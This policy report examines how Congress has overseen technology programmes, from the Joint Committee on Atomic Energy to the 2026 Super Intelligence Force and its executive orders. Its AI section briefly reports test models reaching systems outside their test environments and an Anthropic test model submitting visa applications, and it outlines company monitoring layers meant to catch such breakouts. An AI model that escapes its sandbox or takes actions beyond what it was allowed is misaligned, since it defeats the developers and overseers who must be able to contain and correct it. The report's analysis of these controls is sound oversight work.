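But nearly all the achievements on these lists are things the committee helped build. An overseer also has to ask whether a programme is too dangerous or too expensive, and the members were badly placed to do that because they shared a belief in atomic power. They defended the commission when the House Appropriations Committee criticised its spending. They also helped make many of the decisions they were supposed to review. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred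 understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

The Joint Committee's control of information made it difficult for other members of Congress to correct its mistakes. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. The military had also refused to tell his foreign relations subcommittee about weapons stationed overseas. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971, and was then shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the navy's nuclear programme, had over the committee. Congress as a whole usually saw one bill with no rival proposal, and most members knew too little to challenge it.

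Critics who called the committee a promoter of atomic energy were therefore largely right. But it did not simply follow the commission, and often wanted more reactors and weapons than the commission or the president did. It was very good at making the executive answer to Congress but poor at questioning the technology itself.

### Why Congress abolished it

The committee's enthusiasm became a liability once companies began building nuclear power stations near cities and towns. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had shifted policy towards civilian power, and the commission had to both promote the industry and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s safety groups were attacking this as a conflict of interest. The committee had encouraged the arrangement for years, so it lacked the credibility to fix it.

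The committee's members had also begun to disagree, though its influence had always depended heavily on their unity. Some wanted to turn it into a general energy committee, and others resisted. In 1973 the commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised her staff without the committee's approval. Some members were annoyed and others admired her for it, and the reorganisation went ahead.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, responsible for safety, and an agency for energy research. That October the House gave its Interior Committee a role in overseeing civilian nuclear energy. Two years later a study by the campaign group Common Cause portrayed the Joint Committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

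House Democrats stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its power in January 1977. Many of them wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power and pay more attention to public health, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. A law approved on 20 September then abolished the committee (U.S. Congress, 1977). Under *42 USC 2258*, references to the Joint Committee in older laws now mean whichever House and Senate committees cover the subject. Abolishing the committee ended its monopoly on information but divided responsibility among committees with many other things to do.

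### Which powers Congress could copy

The Supreme Court's ruling against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) would be an obstacle to recreating the committee for another technology. The attorney general had allowed Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, to stay in the United States, and the House passed a resolution overturning that decision, as the law then allowed. The Court held that the resolution was legislation because it changed a person's legal rights, so it had to pass both chambers and go to the president.

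Congress can still require an agency to send its plans to a committee and wait 30 days, as the Atomic Energy Commission had to, but the committee cannot lawfully stop a plan by itself. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a modern committee might get some of the same influence through instructions in appropriations reports.

The right to information is easier to copy, but it is not enough to make oversight effective. When Congress created its House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s, it gave both the right to be kept "fully and currently informed", the same words used in the 1946 Act. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission still called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It proposed a joint committee modelled on the atomic one as a possible remedy, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

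The atomic committee had political advantages that a law could not reproduce. Few other members of Congress knew or cared much about atomic energy, so they let the committee lead. Presidents were often unwilling or unable to resist its demands. The same party controlled both chambers throughout the committee's 30 years, so nobody knows how a joint committee with these powers would work if each party controlled one chamber.

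## How did Congress oversee later technology programmes?

No later technology programme had an overseer as powerful as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress relied on its ordinary committees, its spending bills and its auditors. In several of the best-known cases, its analysts warned of trouble long before Congress acted, and Congress then closed the programme instead of fixing it. But these cases are well known mostly because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how oversight usually works.

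| Programme | What it promised | Public money at stake | What prompted scrutiny | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980–1986 | Fuel from coal and shale equal to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 | Up to $88 billion, of which about $15 billion became available | Missed targets and falling oil prices | Cut its funds in 1984 and cancelled most of the rest in 1985 | Abolition |
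| Superconducting Super Collider, 1987–1993 | The world's largest particle accelerator | An estimate that rose from $5.3 billion to more than $11 billion | Rising costs, poor accounts and the budget deficit | Refused more money for construction | Cancellation after about $2 billion of spending |
| Total Information Awareness, 2002–2003 | Software to detect terrorist plots in large databases | $10 million or $137.5 million in 2003, depending on the definition | Fears about privacy | Demanded a report, then withdrew the money | Closure, with an exemption for some secret work |
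| Solyndra loan guarantee, 2009–2011 | A factory for a new kind of solar panel | $535 million | Doubts about the approval, then bankruptcy | Held hearings and issued subpoenas | Loss of most of the money; the lending programme survived |
| Veterans' health records, since 2018 | One modern records system for all veterans' hospitals | A contract ceiling that rose from $10 billion to $27 billion | The increase itself | Subpoenaed the contractor's executives | The programme continues |

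### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

In June 1980, after the second oil price shock in about six years, Congress created the federal Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies turn coal, shale and tar sands into substitutes for oil and gas. The law set production targets equal to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The Corporation could receive at most $88 billion, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Rothberg, 1983).

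Congress did not hand over all of this at once, and the Corporation could not take on more than $20 billion in liabilities until Congress had approved its long-term strategy. By mid-1982 it had about $14.9 billion available, and it never got more. The approval requirement, which Congress wrote into the original law, probably protected more public money than any later hearing.

Other parts of the law made oversight harder. The Corporation's payments to companies did not appear in the federal budget totals. The law also barred the programme from ending before September 1992, so members who wanted to close it sooner would have to pass another law.

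Congress learned early that the targets were out of reach. The Corporation's board concluded in February 1982 that the targets would be difficult to meet. A year later, Rothberg told Congress that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement, and listed abolishing the Corporation among the options. GAO's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation's Progress in Aiding Synthetic Fuels Development* (1984) reported only minimal progress. The Corporation had signed contracts for two projects, which GAO expected to produce the equivalent of 9,500 barrels a day.

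GAO mainly blamed the energy market. Oil prices had fallen, so companies could no longer expect to sell synthetic fuel at a profit, and they withdrew. Hans Landsberg, in Resources' *The Death of Synfuels*, also blamed Congress for setting a production target at all. He thought the programme should have aimed to learn which processes worked. Reaching the first target would have taken ten plants of a type nobody had yet built, each costing around $4 billion.

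In 1984 Congress tried to repair the programme by dropping the production target and, according to Landsberg, cutting the Corporation's spending authority by nearly half. By then few companies still wanted to take part. In July 1985 the House voted to cut off the remaining funds, but the Corporation then signed several new contracts. The Los Angeles Times' *Votes to Cut Off $7 Billion Out of Fear of Spending Binge* reported that members accused it of "blatant disregard of the public interest". The Corporation's spokeswoman replied that it was using the legal authority it still had.

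The Senate also turned against the Corporation. The *1985 Scorecard Vote* from LCV, an environmental campaign group, records that on 31 October senators voted 58 to 41 to keep considering an amendment that would cancel all but $500 million of the Corporation's remaining $7.5 billion. In December negotiators from the two chambers agreed to cancel about $7 billion and allowed the board to operate for only 60 more days, under tight restrictions. The Corporation closed in April 1986.

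Landsberg thought that abolishing the Corporation might prove unwise, because the country had paid for several years of experience and could have used it to start again with realistic goals. Some of the financing was also well designed. The Corporation often guaranteed companies a price for their fuel, which cost taxpayers nothing unless a plant produced fuel. The EU's AI gigafactory tender similarly pays for computing time only once a centre works.

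### The Superconducting Super Collider

The collider was to be a 54-mile underground ring in Texas where physicists would smash protons together to study the basic nature of matter. Its estimated cost roughly doubled, from the Energy Department's first estimate of $5.3 billion to more than $11 billion, with both figures allowing for inflation during construction. Accounts of the cost often start from $4.4 billion, but that figure is in 1988 dollars.

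Congress had good warning of the risks before it approved the collider's construction. Webre (1988) assessed the project for the Congressional Budget Office in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*. The Department of Energy had built four accelerators in the 1980s. Two had stayed roughly within budget, but the other two had cost 64 and 122 per cent more than planned. If the collider's costs grew by the average for all four, it would cost $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars. Only two of eight prototype magnets had been even partly successful. Instead of approving construction, Congress could wait for more research or join Europe's planned Large Hadron Collider for $1 billion or less.

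Congress chose to build the Superconducting Super Collider. In January 1991 the Department of Energy raised its cost estimate to $8.25 billion and then repeatedly assured Congress that the project would stay within that budget. The summary of GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) warned that the more Congress invested, the more likely it was to continue funding the project.

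GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) found that the main contractor, a group of research universities, still lacked a working system for tracking costs. Its accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million if it had promptly recorded all the cost increases it knew about. Work on tunnels and buildings was 51 per cent over budget.

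By June the estimated total had passed $11 billion, according to GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993). The department had left $1.2 billion out of its estimate because it expected the money to come from other budgets, the state of Texas or foreign governments. The administration also planned to spend less each year and finish three years later, which would add at least $1.6 billion because the project would have to pay staff and overheads for longer.

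Six days before this testimony, the House had voted 280 to 150 to stop funding the collider, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). Supporters kept the project's House critics out of negotiations with the Senate and restored the money. House members resented this, and in October the House insisted on cancellation.

*Looking Back* (1993), which the American Institute of Physics published days after the vote, lists several reasons for the collider's defeat. GAO's findings helped the project's opponents, but so did the budget deficit, the lack of foreign money and the many new members who had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 new House members who voted, 81 opposed the project. The space station had many of the same problems but survived, and it provided far more jobs across more of the country.

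Few members of Congress could judge the physics. One member of the House subcommittee that funded the collider told a department witness, "no one can challenge you, because we don't know a damn thing". In *A bridge too far*, the historian Riordan (2016) argues that the project was too large for American physicists to manage and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable. Congress could have ordered a smaller machine in 1988, but by 1993 the government had already built about 15 miles of tunnel for the large one.

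### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up an office to develop software that would search financial, travel and communications records for signs of terrorist plots. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral and a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. He had been convicted on charges that included lying to Congress, but an appeals court overturned the convictions. When the press drew attention to the project in late 2002, civil liberties groups objected that it could give the government access to vast amounts of information about ordinary people.

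Officials and critics disagreed about what Total Information Awareness cost. The Pentagon said $10 million in 2003, while a privacy group calculated $112 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* explained that the $10 million covered only the work of combining the parts into one system. The office's research projects, many of which could supply those parts, had $137.5 million in all. Neither of the year's two main defence laws mentioned the programme by name, because Congress funds such research through one large account.

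Senator Ron Wyden proposed stopping the programme's funding unless the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence sent Congress a detailed report. The Senate adopted the proposal on 23 January 2003, and both chambers approved it in a spending bill three weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Most reporting requirements carry no penalty, but under this one the whole programme could lose its funding if officials missed the 20 May deadline.

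The administration delivered the report and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In July senators revealed that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market in which traders could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August, and in September Congress barred any further spending on Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress exempted certain counterterrorism tools for foreign intelligence, which it described only in a classified annex.

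At a Senate hearing in 2006, Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, said he did not know, according to a Democracy Now! transcript. The public therefore could not tell how much of the programme Congress had ended.

Congress did act early in this case, setting its condition about a year after the office opened, when DARPA still expected to need several years to build a prototype. Members were reacting to what the technology might do rather than to a failure. But they never settled whether the software could work, which the Congressional Research Service had suggested they examine.

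### Solyndra and the other federal energy loans

Solyndra, a Californian company, made solar panels from glass tubes instead of flat sheets. In September 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan for its new factory, using money from that year's economic stimulus law. The price of ordinary panels then fell sharply. In early 2011 the department let private investors lend the company another $75 million and agreed that they would be repaid before the government. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, after drawing most of the guaranteed loan.

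In July 2010 GAO warned Congress that the department had made conditional promises to some applicants to its lending programme before its outside experts had finished their reviews. Republicans won the House that November, and its Energy and Commerce Committee began investigating Solyndra in February 2011, about six months before the company failed. In July 2011 a subcommittee voted along party lines to subpoena documents from the White House budget office.

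The investigators obtained emails showing that White House officials had pressed for a quick decision so that they could announce the guarantee at a public event, but did not establish that the guarantee was a political favour. In 2015 the Energy Department's inspector general concluded that Solyndra had given the department misleading information about its sales, but that the department had failed to check the company's claims thoroughly.

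Solyndra was a large loss but an unusual one. In April 2015 GAO reported that the department had made about $28 billion in loans and guarantees across its programmes, and that five borrowers had defaulted. The department estimated that those defaults would cost the government $807 million, about 3 per cent of the $28 billion, and Solyndra accounted for well over half of that cost. The estimated lifetime cost of the whole portfolio was $2.2 billion, including losses the department still expected on other loans. Tesla, then a small carmaker, repaid its $465 million loan nine years early.

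These results do not excuse the department's poor checks on Solyndra. But Congress had set aside money for losses because it wanted the department to back projects that banks would not. If no borrower had defaulted, the department would probably have been choosing projects that did not need its help. Congress needed to judge the programme by whether its losses were larger than planned and whether the loans had produced useful factories and power stations, but the House investigation was mostly about Solyndra.

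In 2012 the House passed the No More Solyndras Act, which would have wound down part of the lending programme, but the Senate did not take it up. The programme continued, and the scandal made officials more cautious about new loans.

### The veterans' health records contract

In 2018 the Department of Veterans Affairs hired Cerner, without competitive bidding, to replace its patient records system. The contract had a ceiling of about $10 billion. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. The department later paused the rollout to new hospitals for almost two years because of problems at the first sites, then decided to speed up the rollout. In August 2026 it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $27 billion. Many members of Congress did not know about the increase until reporters found it, according to *Dems demand answers on EHRM contract rise* (Will, 2026).

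The department said it had told several members of Congress in September 2025 that the whole programme would cost an estimated $37.2 billion through 2031. But Democratic committee staff said the department never explained how it had reached that figure or disclosed that nearly $27 billion would go to Oracle. They also said GAO had repeatedly advised the department to follow best practice in its estimates (Will, 2026, *Here’s how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify*).

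An Oracle executive failed to appear at a House hearing on 2 September, and Representative Maxine Dexter, a Democrat in the minority, moved to subpoena the company's leaders. Mike Bost, the Republican chair of the House Veterans' Affairs Committee, repeatedly pressed Democrats to withdraw the motion, according to the committee Democrats' *Subpoenas Served* (2026), a partisan account. Republicans then joined them in a unanimous vote. *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul's ballooning costs* (Graham, 2026) also gives the result as 19 to 0. A minority can therefore obtain a subpoena if members of the majority do not want to be seen voting against it.

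Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, testified on 19 November. The committee summoned Larry Ellison, the company's chairman, for 10 December. Oracle's executives attributed the increase to a larger project, pandemic delays, early customisation and inadequate infrastructure. Members also asked whether Oracle wanted veterans' medical data to train AI. *A 'signal' to government contractors* (Will, 2026) reported that Seema Verma, an Oracle executive vice president, said the company had no access to the data. Representative Nikki Budzinski said Oracle's sales staff had been seeking contract terms that would "virtually allow you to own this data".

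The hearings gave Congress more explanation than the department had volunteered, but did not change the contract. Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, said, "I don't have an option." Congress can still refuse to fund the system each year, but that would be difficult because hospitals already depend on it and the department plans to introduce it at 26 more in 2027.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

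In 1972, Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment to study new technologies, partly because members felt they depended too heavily on the executive for technical advice. The office opened in 1974 and lasted until 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it and chose its studies.

Committees requested most of the studies. The office's staff worked with a panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, then sent a draft to many reviewers. The final report set out what was known, what was uncertain and what Congress could do, but did not recommend a policy. The office produced about 750 studies, on subjects from oil shale and nuclear waste to lie detectors and missile defence. In its last years it had a budget of about $22 million and fewer than 200 staff. GAO mostly examined existing programmes,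 whereas this office could ask whether a technology was likely to work before Congress paid for it.

Republicans took control of both chambers in January 1995 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own budget before cutting other people's. The office was vulnerable because its studies often took more than a year, so some arrived after the relevant vote, and critics said that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives also thought it biased, especially after it questioned whether President Reagan's planned missile shield could work. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative and former head of a glass company, led an effort to save it, but Congress ended its funding and it closed that September. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office is still legally authorised but has no funding.

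Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment argue that Congress has been less able to question technical claims since the office closed. Some evidence supports this. Congress asked GAO to start doing technology assessments in 2002, and GAO set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That same year, a review that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration found gaps in the technical advice available to members. Congress would have had little reason to rebuild this capacity if other bodies had completely replaced the office.

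It is much harder to show that any particular decision would have turned out better if the office had survived. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and the collider both failed while the office was open. In each case Congress also had a clear written warning from another of its agencies and went ahead anyway. The office could not have made members follow advice they found inconvenient. Total Information Awareness is a better example for the office's supporters, because Congress closed that programme with no public study of whether such software could find terrorists without accusing many innocent people.

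### Does Congress act too late?

Congress acted late on synthetic fuels and the collider even though it had been warned about both. Rothberg's warning came almost three years before Congress voted to abolish the Corporation, and Webre's came five years before Congress cancelled the collider. In both cases members acted only when outside events made it politically easier. Oil prices fell, so the country no longer seemed to need synthetic fuel, and concern about the deficit made an expensive science project hard to defend.

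Congress sometimes acted before a programme had failed. The House began investigating Solyndra while the company was still operating, and Congress restricted Total Information Awareness before DARPA had finished a prototype. In both cases, someone had a strong reason to look. House Republicans wanted to scrutinise a Democratic president's energy policy, and privacy groups thought the Pentagon's software threatened people they represented. A programme whose risks are technical and whose supporters come from both parties may attract neither kind of attention.

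The claim that Congress stops programmes more readily than it corrects them fits three of the five cases. The pattern makes sense because a vote to cut off money is simple, and members can cast it without understanding the technology. Fixing the collider would have meant choosing a smaller design, finding new managers and persuading other countries to pay. Partial cuts can also make a project worse, as the plan to spread out the collider's construction would have done. Congress did try to correct the synthetic fuels programme first, but the attempt failed largely because the market had changed.

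A programme also becomes harder to stop once people depend on it. The veterans' records contract has nearly tripled in size, yet Congress has not seriously threatened to end it. The collider, which Congress cancelled, had no users yet, and its jobs were concentrated in one state. An executive AI programme would probably be easiest to correct or stop in its first few years, before other agencies rely on it, but members would still know little about it then.

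### Corrections that nobody remembers

All of these examples are subject to selection bias. Journalists and historians write about programmes that collapse or cause a scandal, and usually not about mistakes that an auditor finds and an agency fixes. A list of famous cases therefore makes oversight look slower and more destructive than it is.

The best-known failures are not always the largest. Besides the Corporation's projects, the Energy Department guaranteed a loan for the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. GAO reported that the plant's owners had borrowed $1.54 billion by July 1985, nearly three times Solyndra's guarantee before adjusting for inflation. They abandoned the plant that year and left the department to run it. Great Plains never became a national symbol as Solyndra did, perhaps because Solyndra failed shortly before a presidential election in which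 the president's energy policy was an issue.

The Energy Department asked Congress for another $180 million for 1995, partly to close down the Super Collider. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) found that the department already had $735 million for this and expected to need only $568 million, not counting any settlement with Texas. Officials had no documents to support the request and told auditors that the $180 million was a "placeholder". Before Congress paid, GAO advised it that the department had not justified the money. GAO lists that advice as implemented.

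Such cases are common, but it is hard to say how much they matter. GAO has typically reported that agencies carry out about three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. Some save billions of dollars, while others make minor changes to paperwork. Agencies might have made some of the changes anyway. The figure also depends partly on GAO's judgement of when a recommendation has been met.

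Some failures of oversight are easy to miss. In 1986, before Congress had approved the Superconducting Super Collider, GAO recommended that the Energy Department tell Congress the full cost of its accelerators, including parts paid for from other budgets. In 1991 the department left $1.2 billion of such costs out of its estimate for the collider, explaining that it had always done its accounts that way.

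## How can Congress oversee an AI task force created by presidential order?

Congress can question the officials who sit on such a task force, demand records from the agencies they run, and attach conditions to those agencies' funding. Overseeing the task force as a body is harder, because no law defines its powers or requires it to report. The current example is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. It followed an executive order in June, another in September and a voluntary agreement with AI companies, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

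### The coordinating office that Congress created

Congress had already given the executive branch a way to coordinate AI policy through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation, after Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill over unrelated provisions. It required the White House science office to set up a National AI Initiative Office and required an interagency committee to write a strategic plan. It also created an advisory committee of outside experts that reports to Congress as well as to the president.

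The Act also requires the interagency committee to send Congress a summary of what agencies plan to spend on AI under the initiative within 90 days of each budget request. The White House has used its yearly research supplement for this, and the edition covering 2026 came out about nine months late. A legal deadline does not guarantee a punctual report, but it applies to every president until Congress changes it, and a congressional committee can point to it when officials miss it.

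A president can revoke an executive order at any time. The legal database Counsel Stack lists President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, in its notes to the 2020 Act. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the Act stayed in force.

Congress has also legislated for a newer coordinating body, the AI Futures Steering Committee inside the Defense Department. The defence authorisation for 2026 created it, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Members of Congress know what to expect from the committee and when, because its duties and deadlines are set in law. It must meet at least once every three months and study topics including the money, staff and infrastructure that military AI will need and how people could override the systems. The deputy secretary of defence must report on its work by 31 January 2027.

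### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order deals mainly with AI models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult several other officials, including the president's science adviser.

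The second was to design a voluntary framework with the companies. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would get early access to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks. The order states that none of this authorizes a compulsory licensing system.

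The administration did not release the framework, and the order does not require it to send Congress anything about the framework, the threshold or the models that meet it, so the arrangement is very hard to judge from outside. If a company declined to take part, or the NSA tested a model and found it dangerous, most members of Congress would have no way of knowing. The choice of trusted partners also deserves scrutiny, because early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable as well as useful for defence.

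The order also moved testing away from the agency that Congress can watch most easily. The Commerce Department set up a centre for testing frontier AI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI in 2025, and later CAISSI. The centre is part of NIST, a scientific agency that does most of its work in public, and it tests models that companies agree to provide. Under the June order, NIST's director only advises on the framework and the benchmark, and is not one of the officials the order names for the NSA director to consult before designating a model. A committee that oversees only CAISSI could therefore miss the classified assessments.

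The order also requires the White House budget director to find out whether existing grant programmes have money that could go to developers of AI tools that find software flaws. This can be a sensible use of grants, but it lets the administration set a new priority without asking for a new appropriation. Committees could ask for the list of programmes and check what each one stopped funding.

Some of the order's results were public. The order called for a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of essential services would share and fix software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

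### A new name for AI, and an agreement with companies

On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

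Adopting the term "super intelligence" could make oversight more difficult. The 2020 Act contains a definition of artificial intelligence, and many later laws refer to it. A president cannot rewrite those laws by order, so the duties they impose still apply. But if agencies adopt a narrower definition of super intelligence for their own records, their totals will no longer match what Congress asked for. Analysts who search federal contracts for "AI" would also miss any that use only the new term. Trump has called on Congress to write the term into law, which would give members a chance to settle the definition.

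On the same day, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

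This is a reasonable design for a company that wants to control its own risks, but a weak source of information for the public because the reports go to the board. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

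The accord may still help Congress more than its drafters intended. If the companies keep their word, they will produce audit reports and board papers about the safety of their most capable models. A committee could subpoena those documents. The companies could object that the documents contain trade secrets, but they could not claim executive privilege for their own audits.

### What the Super Intelligence Force is

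Four officials lead the Force: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The wider membership includes the vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and Sacks, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

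Trump said the Force would coordinate federal work to keep the United States' lead in AI, and would consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and others. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out that he did not say what powers it would have.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The charter gives the Force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to complete a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

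*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes three other tasks. The president's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". This remit is broader than that of the June order, whose benchmark covers only hacking. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the company accord. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents.

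The Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored this warning. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and an executive order or charter cannot by itself legally require a private company to report.

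The Force's members have powers in their other jobs. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and might treat breaking a public promise, such as the accord, as deception. The Defense Department decides which AI companies it buys from. A company may therefore comply with the Force's requests because it fears the FTC or wants to keep a contract. This influence is the most important thing for Congress to examine, because it could be large even if the charter gives the Force no authority over anyone.

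A committee that obtained the charter should check whether the Force can instruct agencies or only advise them, whether it has its own staff and budget, whether companies must use the incident system, and who receives the February report. If the report goes only to the president, Congress should ask for a copy before the deadline, because the White House will be more likely to agree before it has read the conclusions.

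### Which committees are responsible?

No committee has clear responsibility for the whole Force. Committees can claim parts of it through the agencies its leaders run.

| Official | Agency | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Emil Michael | Defense Department | Armed Services | Armed Services |
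| Andrew Ferguson | Federal Trade Commission | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Scott Kupor | Office of Personnel Management | Oversight | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Sean Cairncross | Office of the National Cyber Director | Oversight; Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

Because CAISSI takes part, the House science committee also has an oversight role, and several spending bills fund the agencies involved. An official could truthfully tell each committee that part of a decision was made elsewhere.

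Clayton's position gives the intelligence committees the best claim to oversee the Force as a whole. The Senate Intelligence Committee held his confirmation hearing in July 2026, and Senate committees routinely ask nominees to promise to testify when invited. Congress would find it much harder to question a chair who was only a presidential adviser, such as Wiles, whose job does not require Senate confirmation.

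Clayton's legal duty to keep those committees "fully and currently informed" covers intelligence activities. NSA assessments based on secret knowledge of foreign hackers would probably count. It is much less clear that the duty covers a working group on corporate audits or a report on what the federal government should do about AI. Clayton does that work as the president's AI coordinator, so the White House could argue that the duty does not apply. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the duty to everything the Force does.

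Members could add a reporting duty to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee reported in May, or to next year's version. The bill already has a section changing the director's responsibilities for sharing intelligence, though the committee wrote it more than four months before Trump announced the Force. Intelligence agencies can spend money on intelligence activities only if Congress has specifically authorised it, so the annual bill matters more to them than an authorisation does to most agencies.

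Relying on the intelligence committees has a serious drawback, because they do most of their work in closed session and other members of Congress see little of what they learn. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the same problem. Questions about jobs, consumer protection or the independence of corporate auditors do not need that secrecy, so the commerce and science committees could handle them in public.

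### Classified material

The June order classifies the hacking benchmark, and there are good reasons for some of that secrecy. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out might help criminals choose a model, or show them which defences fail. The case for secrecy is weaker for the number of models tested, the names of participating companies and whether each company acted on the results, because the NSA could publish that information without revealing any method of attack.

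President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide wrongdoing or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders have difficulty enforcing this rule because they cannot see the information. The Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to publish classified material, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. In practice, committees usually negotiate a public summary.

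When Congress asks for test results, officials may cite the June order's promise to protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of developers who provide access to their models. An agency's promise not to publish a company's secrets does not remove Congress's power to investigate. A committee could agree to keep the details confidential, which would make a refusal look less reasonable.

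Clayton's office creates another obstacle to audits. He is one of the few agency heads who can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds. GAO also cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Neither exception should cover ordinary AI policy, but if the same people in his office handle both AI policy and intelligence work, separating the two will take time.

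### Which records laws apply?

Which records laws apply to the Force depends on how it works. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep their records, and the Freedom of Information Act lets the public request them. A body that only advises and assists the president is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Its papers are presidential records, which the public generally cannot request until at least five years after the president leaves office.

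A federal appeals court considered a similar body in *Meyer v. Bush* (1993). President Reagan had created a Task Force on Regulatory Relief, made up of senior officials and led by Vice President George H. W. Bush. The court looked at how closely the task force worked with the president, what authority he had given it, and whether it had a structure of its own. It ruled that the task force was not an agency, so the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get its papers.

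The Force looks much like that task force, because its leaders have other jobs and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. But if the Force itself runs the incident system, collecting warnings from companies, deciding how serious they are and telling agencies what to do, it will be exercising authority of its own, and a court could reasonably treat it as an agency. If Michael runs the system from the Pentagon, the records should be Defense Department records whether or not the Force is an agency.

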